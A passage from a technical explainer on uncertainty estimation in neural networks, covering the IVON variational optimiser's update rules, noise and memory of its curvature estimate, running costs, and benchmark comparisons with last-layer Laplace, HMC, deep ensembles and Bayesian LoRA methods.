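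VOGN is also slow because it has to square each example's gradient before averaging. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, their squares average to 1, but the square of their average is 0. Deep learning software normally returns only the average gradient of a minibatch, the small batch of examples used in one step, and recovering the individual gradients takes extra work. Osawa and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier on ImageNet, and each pass through the data took 76 seconds with VOGN and 44 with Adam. Squaring the minibatch average instead, as Adam does, adds almost no computation, but in Shen and colleagues' comparison on a small image classifier, it gave a test NLL about twice as high.

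### The IVON algorithm

Lin, Schmidt and Khan (2020), in *Handling the Positive-Definite Constraint in the Bayesian Learning Rule*, found a way to estimate the curvature from the ordinary minibatch gradient, and a correction that keeps the variance positive. Shen and colleagues adapted their method to large networks. One step of IVON does the following for every weight:

1. θ = m + σε, where ε is a standard normal random number
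2. ĝ = gradient of the minibatch loss at θ
3. ĥ = ĝ(θ − m)/σ²
4. g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ
5. h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ)
6. ḡ = g/(1 − β₁ᵗ)
7. m ← m − α(ḡ + δm)/(h + δ)
8. σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

**Sampling and the gradient (lines 1 and 2).** IVON adds random noise to every weight and runs the network forwards and backwards once, as in ordinary training. The remaining steps are simple arithmetic on each weight.

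**Curvature (lines 3 and 5).** IVON computes a rough curvature estimate ĥ from the gradient and the displacement θ − m. It then combines ĥ with earlier estimates in a running average h, and β₂ controls how slowly their influence decays.

**Momentum (lines 4 and 6).** As in Adam, g is a running average of recent gradients. It starts at zero, so it is too small at first, and IVON corrects this by dividing it by 1 − β₁ᵗ at step t. IVON doesn't correct h this way, which starts at a positive value h₀.

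Line 7 moves the mean by the averaged gradient, including weight decay, divided by h + δ and multiplied by a learning rate α. Adam divides by the square root of its running average of squared gradients, but IVON takes no square root because h already estimates curvature.

**The new variance (line 8).** This is the balance condition from the variational objective, with h as the estimate of the average curvature.

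For transformers, Shen and colleagues also limit how far a single step can move each weight. In their runs with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they started h at 0.001 and limited the ratio in line 7 to 0.001 in size. At that value of h, every weight whose averaged gradient is larger than about one millionth in size hits the limit. These weights all move by the same amount, so the step is Newton-like only for weights with very small gradients.

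The last term in line 5 keeps the variance positive. Let S be the old value of h + δ, and let d = (1 − β₂)(h − ĥ) be the amount by which the running average alone would lower it. Without the extra term the new value would be S − d, which is negative if d is greater than S. With the extra term it is

S − d + d²/(2S) = S/2 + (S − d)²/(2S)

The squared part can't be negative, so h + δ never falls by more than half in one step, and σ never grows by more than a factor of √2. Lin and colleagues derive the d²/(2S) term from Riemannian geometry. For a single weight, the exact geometric path is S·exp(−d/S), which is positive for every d, and the update uses the first three terms of its series. The d²/(2S) term matters only when d is large. IVON's developers (team-approx-bayes) write in their blog post *Effective Variational Learning with IVON on GPT-2* that one can leave it out if h never becomes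 negative in practice.

### Why the curvature estimate is right on average but noisy

Near m, the gradient at θ is roughly the slope at m plus the curvature times the displacement θ − m. Since θ − m = σε, line 3 gives

ĥ ≈ curvature × ε² + slope × ε/σ

The average of ε² is 1 and the average of ε is 0, so ĥ averages to the curvature. If the loss is not a parabola, integration by parts gives the same result with the curvature averaged over q, which is what the variance formula requires. The estimate includes the part of the Hessian that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits. It also works for ReLU networks, whose loss has kinks where the second derivative does not exist, because averaging over q smooths out the kinks.

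A single estimate is very noisy, mainly because the slope term has the small number σ in its denominator. The slope includes the difference between the minibatch gradient and the gradient over all the data, as well as the effect of the noise in every other weight. The noise in the other weights is independent of this weight's ε, so its effect averages out over many steps, but it can dominate the estimate from any single step.

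Consider one weight with the settings that Shen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10: λ = 50,000, δ = 0.0002 and h = 0.5 at the start. Then

σ = 1/√(50,000 × 0.5002) = 0.0063

Suppose the random draw is ε = 1.5, so θ is 0.0095 above m, and the minibatch gradient there is 0.02. The curvature estimate is

ĥ = 0.02 × 0.0095/0.0063² ≈ 4.74

which is more than nine times the current h. With β₂ = 0.99999, however, the update changes h very little:

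h = 0.99999 × 0.5 + 0.00001 × 4.74 + 0.000000002 = 0.500042

This lowers σ by 0.004%, but a first step with the same gradient would move the mean m by 0.004, or nearly two thirds of σ. That assumes the full learning rate of 0.2 and an optional rescaling by h₀ + δ that Shen and colleagues describe.

If the true curvature is 0.5, the displacement of 0.0095 accounts for 0.0047 of the gradient, and the other 0.0153 is the slope at the mean. With ε = −1.5 and the same minibatch, the gradient would have been about 0.011 and the curvature estimate about −2.5. The two estimates average to 1.1, which is 0.5 × 1.5², and the average over all values of ε is 0.5.

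With a slope of this size, the standard deviation of a single estimate is about 2.5, five times the curvature it estimates. A running average with β₂ = 0.99999 reduces this noise to about 0.006, or 1% of h. With β₂ = 0.999, the value that Shen and colleagues used for Adam on the same task, the noise would be about 11% of h. IVON therefore needs a long running average to get a usable variance.

Training with differential privacy makes the noise worse, because it adds random noise to the gradients to protect individual training examples, and line 3 then divides that noise by σ. In the example above, this would multiply the added noise by about 160. In July 2026, Jamoussi, Dridi and colleagues proposed a variant in *DP-IVON-GRADSQ* that avoids this. It squares the noisy gradient, subtracts the known variance of the added noise, and sets negative results to zero. They describe the result as a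 stabilised stand-in for the curvature, not an unbiased estimate. On CIFAR-10, the variant was competitive with standard private optimisers under weak to moderate privacy but deteriorated under strong privacy.

### The memory of h

With β₂ = 0.99999, h averages the estimates from roughly the last 100,000 steps, and each estimate loses half its influence after about 69,000. With the usual β₁ of 0.9, the gradient average covers about 10 steps, so the mean can respond to a change in the gradients thousands of times faster than the variance.

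Many training runs are too short for the starting value h₀ to stop affecting h. The table shows how much of h₀ remains at the end of three of Shen and colleagues' runs, all with β₂ = 0.99999. The step counts follow from their batch sizes and run lengths.

| Training run | Steps | Share of h₀ remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers on CIFAR-10 | 200,000 | 14% |
| GPT-2 on web text | 100,000 | 37% |
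| Fine-tuning a language model on 2,500 examples | about 800 | 99% |

In the fine-tuning run, a weight's variance ends close to its starting value unless the weight's curvature is far above h₀. The variances then mostly reflect a setting the user chose before training, not the data.

The long memory also limits how fast σ can adjust as the network changes. Suppose the curvature for the weight in the example suddenly falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and stays there. Without noise, h and σ would change as follows.

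| Steps after the change | h | σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0063 |
| 1,000 | 0.496 | 0.0064 |
| 10,000 | 0.457 | 0.0066 |
| 100,000 | 0.216 | 0.0096 |
| Eventually | 0.050 | 0.0200 |

On CIFAR-10, 1,000 steps is one pass through the training data. After ten passes, σ has risen by only 5%, although the new curvature implies a value three times as large.

IVON's Gaussian can narrow quickly if the curvature rises by a large factor, but it usually widens slowly. If the curvature jumped from 0.5 to 50, h would nearly double within 1,000 steps and σ would fall by 29%. If the curvature fell, h could lose only about 1% of its value in 1,000 steps, unless the new curvature estimates were negative on average.

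If epistemic uncertainty changes sharply within a few thousand steps while σ barely changes, the change in uncertainty must come from the means. This matters for Qchohi and Rossi's results because they trained their transformer with IVON. Experimenters can check whether σ changed by recording h at each checkpoint. Shen and colleagues also recommend monitoring h to see whether the variances are reasonable.

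IVON's Gaussian at a checkpoint is centred on the current mean, but because of this memory, its width depends partly on curvature that IVON measured tens of thousands of steps earlier, when the weights were different. A last-layer Laplace fit uses only the current weights. If the two methods show uncertainty changing at different times, the delay in h is one possible reason.

### The effective sample size

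For a given h and δ, σ is proportional to 1/√λ, so quadrupling λ halves every standard deviation. Setting λ to the number of training examples gives the standard Bayesian objective, and Shen and colleagues recommend this value as a starting point. They warn that a much smaller value can make training unstable and a much larger one can shrink the Gaussian until it offers little benefit.

The number of examples isn't always clear. Image classifiers usually train on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each picture, which contain more information than the originals but less than the same number of new pictures. Osawa and colleagues found that ignoring these copies when setting the sample size hurt both performance and calibration with VOGN. They multiplied the sample size by 10 on CIFAR-10, counting five crops and two mirror images, and by 5 on ImageNet. A factor of 10 makes most of the standard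 deviations about three times smaller.

Some users set λ much further from the dataset's size. Chen (2026), in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, fine-tuned an audio-language model with 3 billion weights on about 8,100 questions and set λ to 10 million. Training started with h = 0.001 and no weight decay, so the initial σ was 0.01. If λ had equalled the number of questions, the initial σ would have been 0.35, which is a lot of noise to add to weights during fine-tuning. The larger λ can stabilise training on small datasets, but it makes the Gaussian as narrow as if the dataset were more than 1,000 times larger.

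Chen also varied λ at prediction time. Raising it improved accuracy slightly but made calibration worse. The same trained network can therefore give quite different uncertainty estimates depending on λ, so comparisons between IVON runs need to account for it.

### Running costs

IVON stores a mean, a momentum and a curvature estimate for each weight, while Adam stores a weight, a momentum and an average squared gradient. The two should therefore need similar memory and computation, apart from the computation IVON uses to sample the weights. Shen and colleagues measured these requirements for the small image classifier ResNet-20 and two sizes of GPT-2. AdamW is the common version of Adam with weight decay.

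| Network | Hours, AdamW | Hours, IVON | Memory, AdamW | Memory, IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.7 GB | 1.7 GB |
| GPT-2, 125 million weights | 15.0 | 18.5 | 21.8 GB | 23.2 GB |
| GPT-2, 355 million weights | 37.5 | 44.7 | 23.7 GB | 27.7 GB |

VOGN took 0.68 hours and used 2.0 GB of memory on ResNet-20. IVON took 23% longer than AdamW on the smaller GPT-2 model and 19% longer on the larger one, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the sampling step and possibly to unoptimised code. The additional memory in both cases equals nearly three single-precision numbers per weight. The program has to store the mean while the network runs with the sampled weights, which would explain at least one of those numbers.

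Chen reports a much smaller overhead, about 1%, for a model trained with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones. With LoRA, IVON samples only the additional weights, while the forward and backward passes still go through the whole model.

Reducing the noise in IVON's updates can require far more computation than IVON itself. A variant in *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) corrects each minibatch gradient using gradients from a saved earlier state of the model, including one computed over a much larger batch. It also stores a second curvature estimate and a second set of standard deviations, but most of the overhead comes from the gradients. The basic form of this technique, which recomputes the large-batch gradient over all the data after every pass, triples the number of gradient computations. A simpler way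 to reduce the noise is to draw several weight samples per step and average the results. On a single device, the computation grows with the number of samples. When training already uses several GPUs, each can draw its own sample with no added computation.

Prediction can take as little compute as with an ordinary network if we use only the means, but this gives no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Estimating it requires running the whole network once for each sampled set of weights, which last-layer Laplace avoids. Shen and colleagues used 64 samples for most of their tests. Chen used 8 and found that 4 or fewer could give lower accuracy than the means alone. For GPT-2, averaging improved the predictions only with more than about 8 samples. With 64 samples, estimating uncertainty on 1,000 test questions takes 64,000 forward passes per checkpoint, which is manageable for a small transformer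 but takes a lot of compute for a large language model.

### Limits of the approximation

IVON's Gaussian has no correlations between weights. In the previous section's example of two features that always have equal values, it would be as overconfident about the unfamiliar input as diagonal Laplace. Perfect curvature estimates would not help, because the best uncorrelated Gaussian for that problem is the one that diagonal Laplace gives. IVON covers the earlier layers, which last-layer Laplace treats as certain, but last-layer Laplace can represent correlations within the last layer.

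The Gaussian also describes only one peak of the posterior. Shen and colleagues addressed this by training the network with IVON five times from different starting points and combining the five Gaussians. This improved predictions in their tests, but training takes five times as much computation.

Batch normalisation is a more practical problem. This common type of layer rescales signals using their mean and variance within the current minibatch, and keeps running averages of both for use at prediction time. Shen and colleagues found that IVON does not work well with it but did not establish why, and they used another kind of normalisation for their ImageNet classifier. One plausible explanation is that the running averages mix signals from many weight samples, so they may not suit any particular sample. Abdennadher and Garner trained speech-recognition networks with IVON in *Practical Bayesian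 Inference for Speech SNNs* (April 2026) and found that freezing these running averages made training more stable. Osawa and colleagues did not have this problem with VOGN, although they did not put a distribution over the normalisation layers' own parameters.

IVON can also fail on very small problems. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that IVON diverged for 14 of 20 random seeds on a network with 83 weights and 200 training examples, even with the best settings from a search. Those settings included β₂ = 0.9999. Each step used all the data, so one reported run of 2,000 passes took only 2,000 steps, after which h would still retain 82% of its starting value.

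## Tests on finished networks

Most tests of last-layer Laplace and IVON compare a trained network's predictions with the right answers. These tests show whether the predictions are useful, but not whether the method's Gaussian resembles the true posterior. The best available reference for the true posterior is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the sampling method that needs hundreds of TPUs.

### A competition against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

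The *Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* competition, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, asked entrants to reproduce the predictions of an HMC sampler. For image classifiers, it used two scores. Agreement is the share of test images for which the entry and the sampler rank the same class first. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, so 0 means identical predictions and 1 means no overlap.

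The winning entry used an earlier version of IVON and combined the Gaussians from five training runs. Shen and colleagues report that it achieved 78.7% agreement and a distance of 0.198 on CIFAR-10. The runner-up achieved 77.8% and 0.219 with several runs of SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through. Shen and colleagues later scored the current IVON algorithm in the same way and got 78.2% and 0.204. None of the top three entries used last-layer Laplace.

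Even the winner's predicted class differed from the sampler's on more than a fifth of the images, and less than two percentage points separated the top three entries. Wilson, Lotfi and colleagues, who organised the competition, note in *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) that all the winning entries represented several peaks of the posterior. The result is therefore evidence for combining five runs of IVON, and weaker evidence about the single Gaussian that one run produces.

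The HMC reference is also uncertain, and on unfamiliar images there may be no reliable reference. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) compared separate HMC chains for a CIFAR-10 classifier. If every chain had explored the whole posterior, their predictions would nearly coincide. The chains agreed on 90% of the ordinary test images but on fewer than 60% in some other datasets, and their accuracies differed by up to 8% on some kinds of corrupted image. Resampling within the chains gave at least 94% agreement everywhere, so having too few samples doesn't explain the disagreement.

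An approximation can match the sampler's predictions without matching its distribution over weights. In the earlier example of two features that always have equal values, two distributions can give the same predictions while assigning completely different values to the difference between the weights. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that in the HMC samples for CIFAR-10, weights within the first layers were mostly uncorrelated, but weights in the middle of the network were substantially correlated. IVON's Gaussian has no correlations between weights, so it can't reproduce that distribution, however closely its predictions match the sampler's.

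The competition did not test epistemic uncertainty either, because both scores use only the averaged prediction. An entry could match the sampler perfectly on both scores and still divide the uncertainty differently between epistemic and aleatoric.

### Calibration and unfamiliar images

Shen and colleagues' 2024 paper provides the most direct comparison of the two methods. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier with 272,000 weights, on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over five runs. The baseline is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard optimiser for such networks. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at prediction time and averages the resulting predictions. The last column gives the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.

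| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 | 0.867 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 91.5% | 0.284 | 0.033 | 0.869 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 | 0.880 |
| IVON, means only | 92.5% | 0.256 | 0.034 | not reported |
| IVON, 64 samples | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 | 0.892 |
| Five SGD networks | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 | not reported |
| Five IVON runs | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 | not reported |

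Last-layer Laplace improved calibration slightly over SGD. Its AUROC gain of 0.002 was much smaller than the variation between runs, about 0.01. IVON did better on every measure, although Monte Carlo dropout matched its calibration.

IVON trains a different network from SGD and then averages over a distribution around that network. The row for IVON's means shows the results without averaging. The means alone account for almost half of the improvement in NLL but for little of the improvement in calibration, which comes mostly from averaging. Last-layer Laplace can only do the averaging, since it leaves the trained network unchanged.

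The tuning also favoured IVON. Shen and colleagues, who developed IVON, fixed Laplace's prior precision at 10. This is a reasonable choice because the training loss implies it (50,000 examples times a weight decay of 0.0002), but Laplace users normally tune the prior precision. IVON's starting curvature h₀ was 0.5, which gave the best NLL of the twelve values Shen's team tried on this same network. The results for five of those values show how much the choice matters.

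| h₀ | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9% | 2.303 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 91.7% | 0.278 | 0.060 |
| 0.1 | 92.3% | 0.242 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 92.7% | 0.217 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 92.3% | 0.261 | 0.033 |

IVON's calibration error is higher than SGD's at h₀ = 0.05 and equal to last-layer Laplace's at h₀ = 5. The lowest calibration error of all is at h₀ = 0.001, where the network learned nothing. It gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 10% and is right about 10% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy almost exactly even though its predictions are useless. Calibration error therefore means little without accuracy or NLL.

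IVON's advantage extends to larger networks. On ImageNet, a classifier with 26 million weights had a calibration error of 0.038 with SGD, 0.035 with IVON's means and 0.022 with 64 samples. The one clear exception was ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes, where SGD and IVON's means both had an error of 0.020 and sampling raised it to 0.060. This network was probably too small for the task, since its accuracy was only 51%. Sampling generally makes predictions less confident, which helps an overconfident network but can harm one that is already well calibrated.

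Shen and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on images with artificial distortions such as noise and blur. IVON did best under mild distortion, but SWAG clearly beat it under severe distortion. The ranking on ordinary test images therefore doesn't carry over to very different images.

### Comparisons with ensembles

A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the predictions, without fitting a Gaussian over any network's weights. In the 2024 comparison, an ensemble of five SGD networks had better accuracy and NLL than a single IVON run, but required five times as much training. An ensemble of five IVON runs did better still on both measures, but its calibration error was 0.029, more than three times that of a single IVON run.

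In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) examined such combinations more widely. For each task they trained 30 networks, then built ensembles of up to 20, with and without a distribution around each member. Unlike Shen and colleagues, they tuned Laplace's prior precision, using validation data to choose among 21 values between 0.0001 and 10,000. For IVON they used recommended settings without an extensive search, so the tuning favoured Laplace here.

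The table gives their test NLL for single networks and for ensembles of 20. The two WRNs are image classifiers, and the larger one is WRN-28-10. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The SST-2 task is to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and its network was a small transformer without pre-training.

| Task and network | Plain, 1 | Laplace, 1 | IVON, 1 | Plain, 20 | Laplace, 20 | IVON, 20 |
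|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-16-4 | 0.222 | 0.208 | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.146 | 0.145 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.215 | 0.187 | 0.225 | 0.120 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-16-4 | 1.022 | 0.997 | 0.953 | 0.755 | 0.779 | 0.785 |
| SST-2, transformer | 0.412 | 0.412 | 0.578 | 0.388 | 0.388 | 0.543 |

Among single networks, IVON again beat last-layer Laplace on the smaller image classifier, even when Laplace was tuned. It did worse than Laplace on the larger classifier and much worse on SST-2, where its accuracy was 66% against 82% for the plain network. On a fifth task, predicting the energy of molecules, IVON did not converge to a meaningful solution. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that better tuning would close much of the gap. That is plausible given how sensitive IVON was to h₀ on ResNet-20, but it also means that a new user would have to repeat the tuning to match IVON's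 published scores. Last-layer Laplace is safer because a poor setting can spoil the uncertainty estimates but not the trained network.

The advantage of adding a Gaussian disappeared as the ensembles grew. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, last-layer Laplace was still slightly ahead with two members (0.171 against 0.175) but behind with five (0.154 against 0.151). Using more samples did not help, but shrinking the Gaussians around the members of the Laplace ensembles improved the NLL. Each Gaussian had the width that suited a single network, but disagreement between the members already accounted for much of the same uncertainty, so the ensemble counted some of it twice. The same effect may explain the poor calibration of the five IVON runs.

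Ensembles with Gaussians remained slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but performed somewhat worse on familiar ones. Jordahn and colleagues recommend a plain ensemble, but suggest methods such as last-layer Laplace for users who can't store many networks.

In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) offer an explanation for why ensembles work well. They retrained networks on randomly reweighted copies of the training data, using several random seeds for each copy. This let them separate the disagreement between networks that comes from the data from the disagreement that comes from randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. Most of the disagreement came from training randomness, which is the part a deep ensemble captures. A Gaussian around one finished network describes variation near that network, so it largely misses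 the differences between training runs.

### Language, image and audio models

Large language models are usually too big for a Gaussian over all their weights, so researchers have applied both methods to the additional weights that LoRA trains. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the common choice of eight columns in each thin matrix, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

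*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced the Laplace version, Laplace-LoRA, because large pre-trained models seem reasonably well calibrated but become overconfident when fine-tuned. The Gaussian covers the added weights in every layer, so this is not a last-layer method. According to *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for such methods on multimodal models, Laplace-LoRA fits a Kronecker-factored Gaussian around the fine-tuned weights and replaces the network with its linear approximation there. The logits for a new input then have covariance JΣJᵀ, where Σ is the covariance of the weights and J contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The method can therefore sample logits directly, without running the model again for each set of weights.

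In *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) used IVON to fine-tune Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. Compared with AdamW, IVON improved accuracy by 2.8% and calibration error by 4.6%. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) reports improvements of 1.3% in accuracy and 5.4% in calibration error on commonsense reasoning questions with a newer model of 3 billion weights. IVON was more accurate than the other Bayesian LoRA methods in that study, but its calibration was comparable to theirs. Accuracy and convenience are therefore stronger reasons than better uncertainty estimates to choose IVON over Laplace for language models.

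*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents a competing method that puts a different kind of distribution over the added weights. The paper reports reductions in calibration error of up to 84% in tests on models with 7 to 30 billion weights. Training takes about 1.2 times as much computation as ordinary LoRA.

A more practical test lets the model decline to answer a question. In *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025), Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues fine-tuned three models to answer questions about images. They measured coverage, the largest share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate below a limit. The table shows coverage on VQAv2, a standard set of such questions, with an error limit of 1%. Dropout and IVON each used 64 samples.

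| Model | ECE, AdamW | ECE, dropout | ECE, IVON | Coverage, AdamW | Coverage, dropout | Coverage, IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 0.061 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 10.6% | 16.6% | 19.7% |
| BEiT-3 base | 0.041 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 18.6% | 20.1% | 24.7% |
| BEiT-3 large | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 32.2% | 34.5% | 37.1% |

Dropout and IVON have nearly the same calibration error, but IVON can answer more questions at the same risk. Calibration error measures only whether confidence matches accuracy on average. A model that is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which questions to skip. Coverage, the share of questions a model can answer at a given risk, depends on whether the model is less confident about the questions it gets wrong.

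Wieczorek and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between the sampled networks adds information beyond their average prediction. Their confidence score was the top answer's mean probability across samples minus its standard deviation. On NLVR2, where the model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of images, this raised the base model's coverage at a 0.5% error limit from 10.6% to 15.4%. On VQAv2 the gains were about one percentage point or less. The same score gave no consistent benefit with dropout. This is some of the more direct evidence that the spread of IVON's samples contains information missing from the averaged prediction, although it concerns only the strictest error limits.

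Using IVON's means alone was less reliable. It improved coverage for all three models on VQAv2, but on NLVR2 the large model's coverage at a 1% limit was 31.1%, compared with 41.1% for AdamW and 49.2% for IVON with 64 samples.

Chen used the same kind of test in 2026 for multiple-choice questions about audio recordings, such as identifying a whale's call or putting sounds in order. Averaged over three sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.162 with AdamW, 0.117 with IVON's means and 0.100 with eight samples from IVON. Accuracy stayed at about 80%. With all the questions pooled, coverage at a 5% error limit rose from 41.8% with AdamW to 58.4% with IVON and sampling.

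Almost three quarters of that improvement in calibration came from the means, the reverse of the result for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Chen's very large λ made the Gaussian narrow, so the samples could not differ much from the means. A low calibration error after training with IVON therefore does not always show that the Gaussian is good, because IVON sometimes just finds a less overconfident network.

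In April 2026, Abdennadher and Garner reported a similar improvement in speech-recognition networks. On a set of 35 spoken commands, IVON reduced the calibration error from 0.022 to 0.013 and raised accuracy from 77.0% to 79.9%. However, the IVON runs also used a smaller batch size and no dropout, so the optimiser may not account for all of the improvement.

### Problems with splitting the uncertainty

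Accuracy, NLL and calibration error depend only on the averaged prediction, so good scores on them do not validate the split into epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty that studies of training dynamics usually make. The entropy formula for that split also has some awkward properties.

Suppose the sampled networks' probabilities for "yes" are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which looks like complete ignorance. The average probability is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. The individual entropies average 0.5 nats, so the formula attributes 72% of the uncertainty to the data and leaves only 0.193 nats for the epistemic part. If half the networks were certain of "yes" and half were certain of "no", all 0.693 nats would be epistemic.

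The formula is defensible if the epistemic term is read as Jain and Bates explain it, as the expected reduction in uncertainty about the answer from learning the true weights. In the evenly spread case, learning the weights would reveal the true probability of "yes", which would still leave an average of 0.5 nats of uncertainty about the answer. So 0.193 correctly measures how much we would gain by knowing the weights, but it doesn't measure how little we know about them.

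The aleatoric term is harder to defend as a measure of noise in the data. Before a network has learned an arithmetic rule, all its sampled versions may give each of 29 possible answers about the same probability. The formula then gives 3.37 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and almost no epistemic uncertainty, even if each problem has only one right answer. Epistemic uncertainty rises as the sampled versions begin to give higher probability to different answers, and falls once they agree on the right one. A peak in epistemic uncertainty during training can therefore occur just because the network starts by giving every answer about the same probability.

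The two parts are also linked mathematically. For a yes-or-no question with a small uncertainty about the weights, Jain and Bates's analysis gives

epistemic uncertainty ≈ (variance of p) / (2p(1 − p))

where p is the probability of "yes". If v is the variance of the logit, the variance of p is about p²(1 − p)²v, so the formula becomes p(1 − p)v/2. With v = 0.1, epistemic uncertainty is 0.0125 nats at p = 0.5 and 0.0005 nats at p = 0.99. It falls by a factor of 25 although the logit is exactly as uncertain as before. Aleatoric uncertainty falls too, because the prediction has become more confident. Training usually makes networks more confident, so both curves can decline together without any narrowing of the Gaussian. Recording the variance of the logits as well would reveal this.

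Gillis and Trappenberg contrast the entropy formula with measures that compare the sampled networks in pairs, such as the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between two networks' predictions. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 1.76 nats and the entropy formula gives 0.37. For 0.99 and 0.01, they are 4.50 and 0.64. The pairwise measure has no upper limit, so it keeps rising as disagreement grows, but a single probability close to zero can dominate it.

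Epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data, whichever measure one uses. Jain and Bates prove that, with enough data, the entropy version is inversely proportional to the number of training examples, so doubling the data halves it. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights describes the data exactly and that the data can identify that setting. Neural networks violate the second assumption, since many settings of the weights give the same outputs. The rate is therefore a useful benchmark for comparing finished networks trained on different amounts of data, though networks need not follow it. It doesn't describe how uncertainty changes during a single training run, because the amount of data stays fixed.

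### From a final score to a trajectory

A calibration error of 0.008, measured for one Gaussian around one set of weights with settings that worked well at the end of training, doesn't show that the same method is well calibrated at step 500. In the CIFAR-10 runs, IVON's Hessian estimate h still retains 90% of its starting value, h₀, after 10,000 steps, one twentieth of the way through training. Early uncertainty estimates therefore depend much more on h₀ than the final score does. Last-layer Laplace has a similar problem with its prior precision when the features change scale.

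A value of h₀ that is good for tracking a training run can be poor for the finished network, and the reverse may also hold. When Shen and colleagues used IVON's variances to estimate test loss during training, they searched for an h₀ that made the estimates accurate without losing much test accuracy. They settled on 0.1 for two CIFAR-10 classifiers, although they had used 0.5 for the final scores of the same networks. On ResNet-20, an h₀ of 0.1 gives a final calibration error of 0.039, about as bad as SGD's.

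Tracking uncertainty during training requires tests at the checkpoints, not only on the finished network. With held-out labels, one can compute NLL and coverage at each checkpoint and see whether the network misclassifies the inputs with the most disagreement. This takes no extra training and can show whether the estimate is informative early on as well as at the end.

Another check is to train several networks with different seeds and compare their disagreement at each step with the estimate from a single run. This takes more computation, and the disagreement can mislead when generalisation is sudden. If one network learns the rule at step 10,000 and another at step 12,000, they will disagree strongly in between, even if each assigns high probability to its answers. The peak in disagreement would reflect the difference in timing between the runs. Aligning the runs by test accuracy instead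 of by step would help to remove this peak.

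## Whether the last layer carries the network's uncertainty

Last-layer Laplace treats everything before the final layer as known. Gillis and Trappenberg count this among the method's limitations, because the earlier layers also learned their features from limited data, so those features are uncertain too. In contrast, *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) suggests that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves.

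The two papers also give different accounts of a 2020 study by Brosse and colleagues, which compared last-layer methods with methods that cover the whole network. Wilson and colleagues cite it as showing that the two kinds of method perform comparably, while Gillis and Trappenberg cite it as showing that dropout in the last layer recovers only part of the benefit of full dropout or an ensemble.

### What freezing the earlier layers can hide

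One example is a network with three weights. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, computes a single feature, u₁x₁ + u₂x₂, and multiplies that feature by the final weight v to give the output. After training, u₁ = 1, u₂ = 0 and v = 1. All 100 training examples have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so they contain no information about u₂. The noise variance and the prior precision are both 1.

For a familiar input, (1, 0), a Gaussian over v alone gives the output a variance of 0.010, as does a Gaussian over all three weights with the network replaced by its linear approximation. For the unfamiliar input (1, 5), the variance with all three weights rises to 25, but the last-layer variance is still 0.010 because u₂ = 0, so the feature is unchanged.

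If the prior precision and noise level are the same, adding weights to the Gaussian can never lower the variance of an output. Last-layer Laplace therefore never gives a higher variance than the full linear approximation. If the shortfall is the same proportion on every input, a wider prior corrects it. A shortfall concentrated on particular inputs, as in this example, is a problem because it changes which inputs look uncertain. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of final features, so an unfamiliar input has more chances to activate one whose weight the training data left undetermined, as happened in the earlier two-feature example. How often this happens has to be measured in experiments.

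### The two kernels and their free energy

Wilson and colleagues compare two linear approximations of the same network, one in the final weights and one in all the weights. A Gaussian over the weights of a linear model makes its outputs jointly Gaussian. The covariance of the outputs for inputs x and x′ is k(x, x′)/δ, where δ is again the prior precision and k is a function called the kernel:

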